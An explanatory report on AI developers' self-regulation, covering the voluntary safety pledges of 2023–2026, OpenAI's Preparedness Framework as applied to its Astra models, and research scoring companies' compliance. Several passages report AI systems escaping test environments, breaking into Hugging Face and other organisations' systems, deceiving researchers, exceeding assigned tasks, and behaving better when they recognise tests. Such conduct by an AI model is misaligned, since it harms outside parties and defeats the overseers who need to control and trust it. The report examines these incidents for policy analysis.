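# The limits of self-regulation by AI developers

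## What self-regulation means, and what AI developers have promised

Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, either individually or as an industry. Stockbrokers, chemical makers, film studios and advertisers have governed part of their conduct this way. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), it is also the main check on the safety of new AI models. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities against the company's own criteria, and decides whether to release it. Some states have passed AI laws, but Congress has not set the tests or the standard for passing them.

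Much of self-regulation happens through internal controls, which are a company's procedures for preventing or catching failures, such as a required test before release. Outsiders see more of the voluntary commitments, which are public promises about conduct that no law required the company to make. The best-known AI commitments date from July 2023, May 2024, September 2026 and December 2026.

### Who writes, checks and enforces the rules

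Some forms of self-regulation are much stricter than others, depending on who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, and who can punish companies that do not.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | The company | Its own staff, or an assessor it hires | Its own management or board | An AI developer's policy on testing models before release |
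| Industry club | The member companies together | The members or their trade association | The association, usually by expulsion at most | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | An industry body, with a government agency's approval | The body's own examiners | The body, through fines and bans, with the agency behind it | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission |
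| Direct regulation | A legislature or government agency | Government inspectors | The agency and the courts | The US Food and Drug Administration, whose approval a new medicine needs before sale |

AI safety in the United States falls mostly in the top row. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The company can also rewrite its framework. Some developers have an outside assessor, an organisation separate from the developer, test their models or review their safety claims. This improves the check, but the arrangement still belongs in the top row if the company picks the assessor, sets the scope of the assessment and may ignore the findings.

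Governments can take part in self-regulation. A president may press companies into a pledge, host the signing and ask for progress reports afterwards. The pledge is still self-regulation unless some agency can penalise a company for breaking it.

There are decent reasons for leaving rules to companies. The people who understand a new model best usually work for the company that built it, and a company can change its testing rules in a week, while a legislature may need years. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report from the House's own AI task force (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). His remark is good evidence that lawmaking is slow. But whether companies use their greater speed to write strict rules depends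 on what they know and what they stand to gain.

### Why a company's choices may not serve the public

A developer's staff know how a model behaved in testing, which warnings colleagues raised and how long the company allowed for checks. Regulators, customers and the public know much less about the product's risks, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The newspaper had seen company emails, without which outsiders would have had little chance of learning about the concerns. Customers will not pay extra for care they cannot see, so careful developers are rewarded less than they should be.

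That month, President Donald Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for somebody to come in and examine these models because "they're very complex." That complexity is a reason to rely on insiders with the expertise, but it also makes their mistakes harder for anyone else to catch.

Insiders' knowledge would matter less if they had nothing at stake. A conflict of interest arises when the person or body judging a risk gains from a particular answer, and a developer that judges its own model too dangerous to sell gives up the revenue. The sums are large. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such an interest can affect judgments even when everyone is honest, because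 test results are often ambiguous and people under pressure to ship a product may read them generously. A hired auditor who hopes for another contract can face the same conflict.

Even an honest and well-informed company may spend too little on safety if the damage falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers, which is called an externality. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they harmed an organisation that had no part in OpenAI's decisions about testing. The day after the September agreement, Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that developers race and make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". He wanted legal liability and regulation, which would make developers bear some of those costs.

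When several companies try to be careful together, they face the problem of free riding, in which a company benefits from the others' effort without contributing. As an invented example, suppose that six developers can each pay 10 for a longer round of safety testing, and that each round is worth 3 to all six because fewer accidents mean more public trust in AI. If all six test, each gains 18 and pays 10, for a net gain of 8. If one skips the testing while the other five do it, that one gains 15 and pays nothing. If nobody tests, nobody gains anything. All six would rather everyone tested than nobody did, yet each does better by skipping, whatever the others do.

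In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. In theory, any of their companies could have slowed down alone, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that competition and the profit motive stood in the way. The industry's proposals therefore relied on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

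### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More companies joined later. There were eight commitments, which EPIC, in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), listed within days of the announcement:

- testing the security of models before release
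- sharing information about how to manage AI risks
- investing in cybersecurity
- exploring "bug bounties", which are payments to outsiders who report flaws
- researching watermarks and similar ways for people to recognise AI-generated content
- reporting publicly on what AI systems can and cannot do
- researching risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- deploying advanced AI more widely

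These commitments vary widely in how demanding they are. An outsider can check for a public report on a model's limits, but a promise to invest or do research is much looser, since almost any amount of spending would satisfy it. The last item commits the companies to something they already wanted to do. EPIC, a US privacy group, complained at the time that the White House gave no method for holding anyone to the list. Researchers have since scored the companies against it.

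The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The first sixteen signatories included companies from outside the United States, such as Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to name the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

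This promise was more exact than any of the eight from 2023 because it described a situation in which a company would have to stop. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, so the Seoul pledge left every company in the top row of the table.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The next major pledge came after a run of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and they signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Alongside Trump, Sundar Pichai signed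 for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. All six companies are American. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 pledge, did not sign.

News coverage uses two names for this document. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls it the Joint Commitment, while Mascellino and Basu both call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The date, the six companies, the four layers of controls and the passage about future laws all match, so it is a single document. The second name reflects Trump's vocabulary. On the same day as the accord, he signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026),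 in *AISN #83*, explained that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, so the agreement is not limited to future machines that outthink people.

The document runs to about a page, plus signatures. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is a fair one-line statement of self-regulation. Each company then undertakes to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

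1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The named areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces.
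2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This design resembles corporate financial oversight, in which staff keep the accounts, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits them, and a board committee reads the results. For a company on the US stock market, however, the law requires the outside audit, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Under the Joint Commitment, the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the four layers include no duty to publish them. The company also chooses the auditor and decides how much access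 to give. The layers don't specify any finding that would block a release, so the Joint Commitment is weaker than the Seoul pledge on this point.

It is also firmer than the 2023 list because outsiders can find out whether a company has a board committee and an external auditor. They can't check a promise to invest in cybersecurity as easily. It is much harder for them to tell whether the committee and the auditor do their jobs well.

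The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, a step towards the industry club in the table's second row. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to take the steps whether or not that happened.

The agreement came with no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He also said "It's almost like a constitution", CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Courts normally enforce a constitution, but a company that breaks this agreement would not be fined or lose permission to operate. It would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. Trump did name the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball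 noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers and so is the more natural agency to judge whether a developer has kept its word.

In early December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on a timetable. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed a date. The dates at least make it possible to tell when a company is late, which the text signed in September did not.

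Reactions depended on what people thought the agreement was for. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw the agreement as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step, with other questions still open. Amodei and Zuckerberg, two of the six people who signed for the companies, each called it "a start", so they did not regard it as sufficient.

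### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent pledge, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, is also the most general. On 17 September 2026, King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland to ask whether they could agree on shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, ran confidential talks over the autumn and launched the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants.

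*Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists the headings of the ten principles. Several concern the conduct of developers: prudence at the frontier, accountability for those with power, human responsibility where the stakes are highest, and AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design. Others express hopes that AI will drive human progress, serve people and the environment, share its benefits and burdens fairly, and widen access to fulfilling work and education. One heading extends the principles to the physical world as well as the digital.

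The "practical implications" under the headings have more substance. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI contributes to the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. There is also a warning that data centres may not be environmentally or politically sustainable if companies build them without involving local communities. This externality has begun to affect developers themselves.

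Exactly what the companies have agreed to is not entirely clear. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, called them signatories. The Straits Times, in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), wrote that the guidelines were "developed with" them, and the Ditchley Foundation's announcement refers to participants and contributors. Helping to draft a text is a weaker commitment than signing it. Either way, the foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, and the principles carry no penalties and no body checks compliance.

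Thesis9 argued that they could still be useful, because campaigners, journalists and politicians can quote them when a company behaves differently. That is plausible for a visible change such as removing the right to a human appeal. Quoting them would help less if a company quietly cut a safety test short, because critics would first have to find out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

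For now, the companies still make most of those decisions under all four pledges. This arrangement has three main limits. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's safeguards, the measures that reduce the harm its models can do. The companies profit from the decisions that their rules should restrain. Harms can also spread beyond any one company's product to places where its rules do not apply.

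## How a company's own safety rules work, and what they have stopped

The big developers' safety frameworks mostly follow the same plan. The company names a dangerous ability, sets a limit for it, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards before releasing a model that exceeds the limit. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies borrow from each other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in its footnotes that the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

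OpenAI's framework is the easiest to see in practice because in August and September 2026 the company published a running account of how it applied the rules to one model, Astra. Because the account comes from OpenAI, it is better evidence of how the steps work than of their effectiveness.

### From a named danger to a release decision

OpenAI tracks three dangers under its framework: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger qualifies only if it has a plausible route to severe harm and the company can measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Safety Advisory Group,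 a group of company leaders, approves the account of how each harm could happen.

Deciding which risks belong on which list takes a lot of judgement, before anyone has tested a model. OpenAI, for instance, puts nuclear and radiological threats on a second list of risks, which it studies without setting formal thresholds. A harm that built up slowly and could be reversed would not qualify for the main list, however many people it affected.

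Each tracked danger has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human guidance. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model requires them during development too, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

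These definitions are fairly specific, but words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for interpretation. One of the thresholds for AI research is more exact. It would be met if AI cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and kept it there for several months. That would be easier to check, at least for someone with access to OpenAI's records.

OpenAI's staff run most of the tests. On 7 August 2026 the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached that view the night before, based on expert opinion and a few days of internal results, and it tightened security without waiting for the remaining tests.

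By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, and it gave its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in Astra's training data, so staff built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

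Working exploits are good evidence of a dangerous ability, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. But OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system counted as success against "many" critical systems. It took the cautious view that it did, though another company could have concluded otherwise from the same results.

Testing how a model will behave is much harder than testing what it can do. Alignment is developers' term for whether a model behaves as they intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, which try to provoke bad behaviour. Each has weaknesses. For example, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Testing can also do harm directly. During one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, its models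 broke into Hugging Face.

The company then decides which safeguards the model needs. With Astra, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using the model and against the model attacking something on its own. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, put filters around it, and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test whether a model would attack on its own, staff built decoys modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. These gave the model a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

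OpenAI's rule requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no threshold for what is sufficient. Astra failed to refuse about one jailbreak request in twelve, and OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch those requests. Whether that is enough depends on how often criminals try and how much damage one success would do, and nobody knows either precisely. OpenAI would like to go further and write safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it called them an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries would be difficult.

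Three groups share OpenAI's release decisions. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. The Decoder reported in 2024 that this committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns. The chief executive therefore does not decide alone, but everyone involved works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

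OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, and began releasing the model within about a week, according to Fortune (2026). During those 25 days it paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security controls and continued the rest. Because the 2025 framework had left the safeguard standard for Critical models to be written later, OpenAI both set the standard and judged that Astra met it, while it had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

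When OpenAI releases a leading model, it publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

The last step is to watch for incidents, which can happen long before a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and public release, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the arrangements in detail. During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet. When employees start using the model, it has access to the company's source code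 and internal messages, which greatly increases the risk. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

An incident on 20 September tested these arrangements. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, exploited a fault in how the training environment looked up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

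A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had set a stricter target for its most serious alerts. Staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alarm was false. If this alarm was one of those, they missed the target by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, which was expensive. By November it had made a real improvement, a system that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though somebody still had to give that order.

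### Releases that companies delayed, limited or dropped

The clearest case of internal controls overriding a commercial plan is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had intended to launch in October 2026 but cancelled. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

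On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in the words of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain explained that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It seems that the persistence that would have helped sell the model was closely related to its unauthorised behaviour.

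Outsiders know that OpenAI planned to sell a model and then did not. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes a publicity exercise less likely, although the news came out the day before the company signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the rest, because only OpenAI knows how often the model misbehaved, what standard it had to meet, and whether an earlier model would have met it. Headlines even differed on whether OpenAI had delayed, shelved or cancelled the model.

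The sacrifice was also fairly short. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only that month, so OpenAI still had a new flagship product. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195*.

Anthropic had made a different kind of decision in April 2026, when it limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. The restriction itself was visible to anyone who wanted the model and could not get it.

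Outsiders could also partly check the reason for it, and Anthropic had not invented the danger. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

On 9 June, about two months after the restriction, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic itself decided that they were good enough to end the wait. Outsiders could see the wider release but not the internal discussion of how much risk remained.

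Internal controls have also slowed training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. However, OpenAI took these steps only after the break-in, and it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools.

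In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) classed the episode as a hazard because no harm had occurred. A delay makes particular sense for such a model because the company cannot recall downloaded copies.

In March 2026 OpenAI shelved plans for an erotic chatbot it called "adult mode". Business Today (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that employees and investors had worried about emotional dependence and children seeing explicit material. OpenAI was also cutting back on experiments to focus on its main products, so safety was probably not the only reason.

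A company may release a model cautiously because a government asked it to, rather than because of its own internal controls. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. To outsiders, a release slowed at a government's request can look much like one the company chose to slow.

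### The case for leaving the rules to companies

Tests that no US law set led both OpenAI and Anthropic to limit or withhold products they could have sold. These decisions are evidence that self-regulation is not merely for show, and they support three arguments for letting companies write the rules.

The companies' expertise helped in testing Astra. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen the answers to a test, its staff could make a new one within weeks. OpenAI's monitoring software examines the model's internal activity as the model produces each fragment of text, which an outsider could not do without the company's permission. A government agency could hire some of these experts, but it would still need access to the model and have to keep up with changes in how companies build their models.

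Companies can also change course much faster than Congress. Within about six weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused training, further isolated its research systems and required monitoring for more of its work. It had also begun to revise its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

This argument is limited because officials can act fast when they ask for something informally, as the GPT-5.6 request showed, and because a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them. Fortune (2025) pointed to a line in OpenAI's framework about how the company might respond if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

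Finally, companies can prepare for dangers that lawmakers have not yet dealt with. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before it thought any of its models were close to the abilities the framework covers. When Astra's results came in, staff already had a definition of Critical to compare them with and a list of things to do, although the list lacked a safeguard standard.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives this argument some support. It rates twenty ways of governing AI models while people are using them, by monitoring what a model does, verifying claims about it, or enforcing limits on it. A major provider already uses the underlying technology for fifteen of them. A second person independently rated seven and agreed exactly on five, with small differences on the other two, so the ratings do not depend much on one person's opinion.

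Most of that technology belongs to AI companies and cloud providers, which can use it without waiting for a law. Ansari found that the tools are ready only if the deployer, the company running the model, cooperates and users have no more than moderate skill at getting round controls. A company that has chosen its own rules is likely to cooperate at first. But a high readiness rating means only that the technology exists, and doesn't show that it gives the public reliable assurance. Much of the benefit disappears if the company stops cooperating.

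These arguments help explain why Londono welcomed the Joint Commitment. Companies could share the methods that have worked and turn them into common rules while Congress decides what to do. OpenAI has said it will build voluntary standards with other developers now, "with or without government support". But Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the agreement leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

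Wheeler has a point that the expertise argument does not answer. Experts inside a company can protect the public only if managers keep them and listen to them. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed severe risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Outsiders would struggle to tell who is right, because a company can change what a team does without renaming it, or rename a team whose work continues.

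In July 2026 the heads of the three leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted independent testing in addition to in-house expertise. They differed on how large a role the US government should have, according to Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). The best case for self-regulation therefore supports letting companies write and run many of the tests, especially for new dangers, but not letting them alone judge the results.

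### When a company is likely to stop itself

Internal controls should work best when the harm would fall on the company or its customers, the test result is clear, and waiting does the company little harm. For instance, a bank has good reasons to fix an app that loses its customers' money, because the loss is obvious, the customers will complain, and a day's delay does the bank little harm. The AI cases meet these conditions only partly.

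| Case | Who would bear most of the harm | How clear the test was | What waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | Customers giving the model tasks | Clear examples of bad behaviour, but no public pass mark | A planned October launch, soon after another flagship release |
| GPT-6 Astra, delayed and then released with limits | Strangers whose systems criminals or the model might attack | Clear on hacking ability, vague on whether safeguards were enough | Several weeks, plus the computing power for monitoring |
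| Mythos Preview, restricted | Strangers whose systems criminals might attack | Fairly clear on exploiting flaws, less so on finding them | About two months without general sales of a model of this class |
| Adult mode, shelved | Customers, including children | No obvious threshold | A side project |

The first condition matters less than one might expect. The companies behind GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview acted even though the people most at risk were strangers. They may have acted partly out of self-interest, because a serious cyberattack traced to a company's model would damage the company's reputation and could lead to lawsuits. That motive would be weaker for harms that nobody could trace to a particular model.

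A clear test seems to help, though mostly with finding the danger. It is harder for a manager to dispute a working exploit than to dispute what "sufficiently minimize" requires. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to continue. Both may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards, but without a common standard outsiders had no obvious way to tell. Adult mode is a partial exception, since OpenAI dropped it without any clear threshold. Employees and investors were uneasy, and the product was easy to give up.

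These cases best fit the view that a company's safety rules hold when delay costs it little. The companies gave up weeks or months of sales, or a side project, but none permanently abandoned a model on which its business depended. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development together. Many of these employees know from experience what a delay costs, and they evidently did not expect their employers to accept a long one voluntarily.

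Four cases are too few to settle how much each condition matters, and they are not a random sample. The public is much less likely to hear about a model that a company released despite poor test results than about a release it cancelled, especially if a newspaper finds out about the cancellation or the company wants credit for its caution.

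## How far companies have kept their voluntary promises

Measuring how often companies keep their promises requires checking every signatory against the full list of commitments. Researchers have done this in detail for the White House commitments of 2023 and a 2024 agreement on elections, and more roughly for the Seoul commitments. In all three cases, they relied mostly on what the companies had published or were willing to put in writing when asked.

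### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments, the first seven and the nine that joined later.

The White House's wording was too vague to score directly, so the researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the commitments. For example, the commitment on letting outsiders report flaws became two indicators: whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its bug bounty programme covers AI systems. The researchers scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores in total.

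For each score, the researchers searched blog posts, research papers, model documentation and policies that the company had released by 31 December 2024. The company got one point if these documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Two of them scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. The two scorers disagreed often for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the commitments.

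A company's total is its share of the 30 points. OpenAI earned 25, and 25 divided by 30 is 83.3%, the highest score. It missed the points for:

- having a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee stealing a model
- reporting its model's limitations
- reporting which uses suit the model
- empowering its trust and safety team
- helping citizens understand AI

The average score was 16 out of 30 points (53.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

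Early signatories did much better than later ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The individual scores suggest that the type of company matters more than when it signed. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Those companies had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. Inflection is a single case, but it shows that signing early did not guarantee a good score.

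Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. Only Anthropic described a programme to counter insider threats.

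The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated content. This overstates compliance, because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84%. Scores for protecting model weights were biased downward, because some signatories largely do not develop models and could score zero despite having few weights to protect. But even the six Forum members, which all had valuable weights, earned only 8 of the 18 points available to them.

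### What a score based on public documents means

A company can keep a commitment and still score zero, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had done so. The company might have excellent defences around its weights but not want to describe them to potential thieves, or it might have given a government information that it cannot publish. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything.

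A company can also score well despite evidence that it fell short. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before others do. Yet *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Transformer, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the *Post* that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded all news reports, so this one could not affect OpenAI's score.

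The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps when the same company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House had never defined what would count as enough, so the researchers settled for a minimum standard they could defend.

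Wang and colleagues scored the companies only on the companies' own public documents. The companies had made their promises publicly, to a president, and had spoken in favour of transparency, so it was fair to ask them for public evidence. Any of them could also have raised its score by publishing more. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about the security of model weights would help attackers. But for each of the three indicators on this topic, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

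These are good reasons if the aim is to measure accountability. The scores are a weaker guide to safety, because a company with a large policy staff will find it easier to produce the right documents. They also don't measure what difference the pledge made, since a company that had run a bug bounty for years before signing would still get the point. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies fill that gap by reporting, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment.

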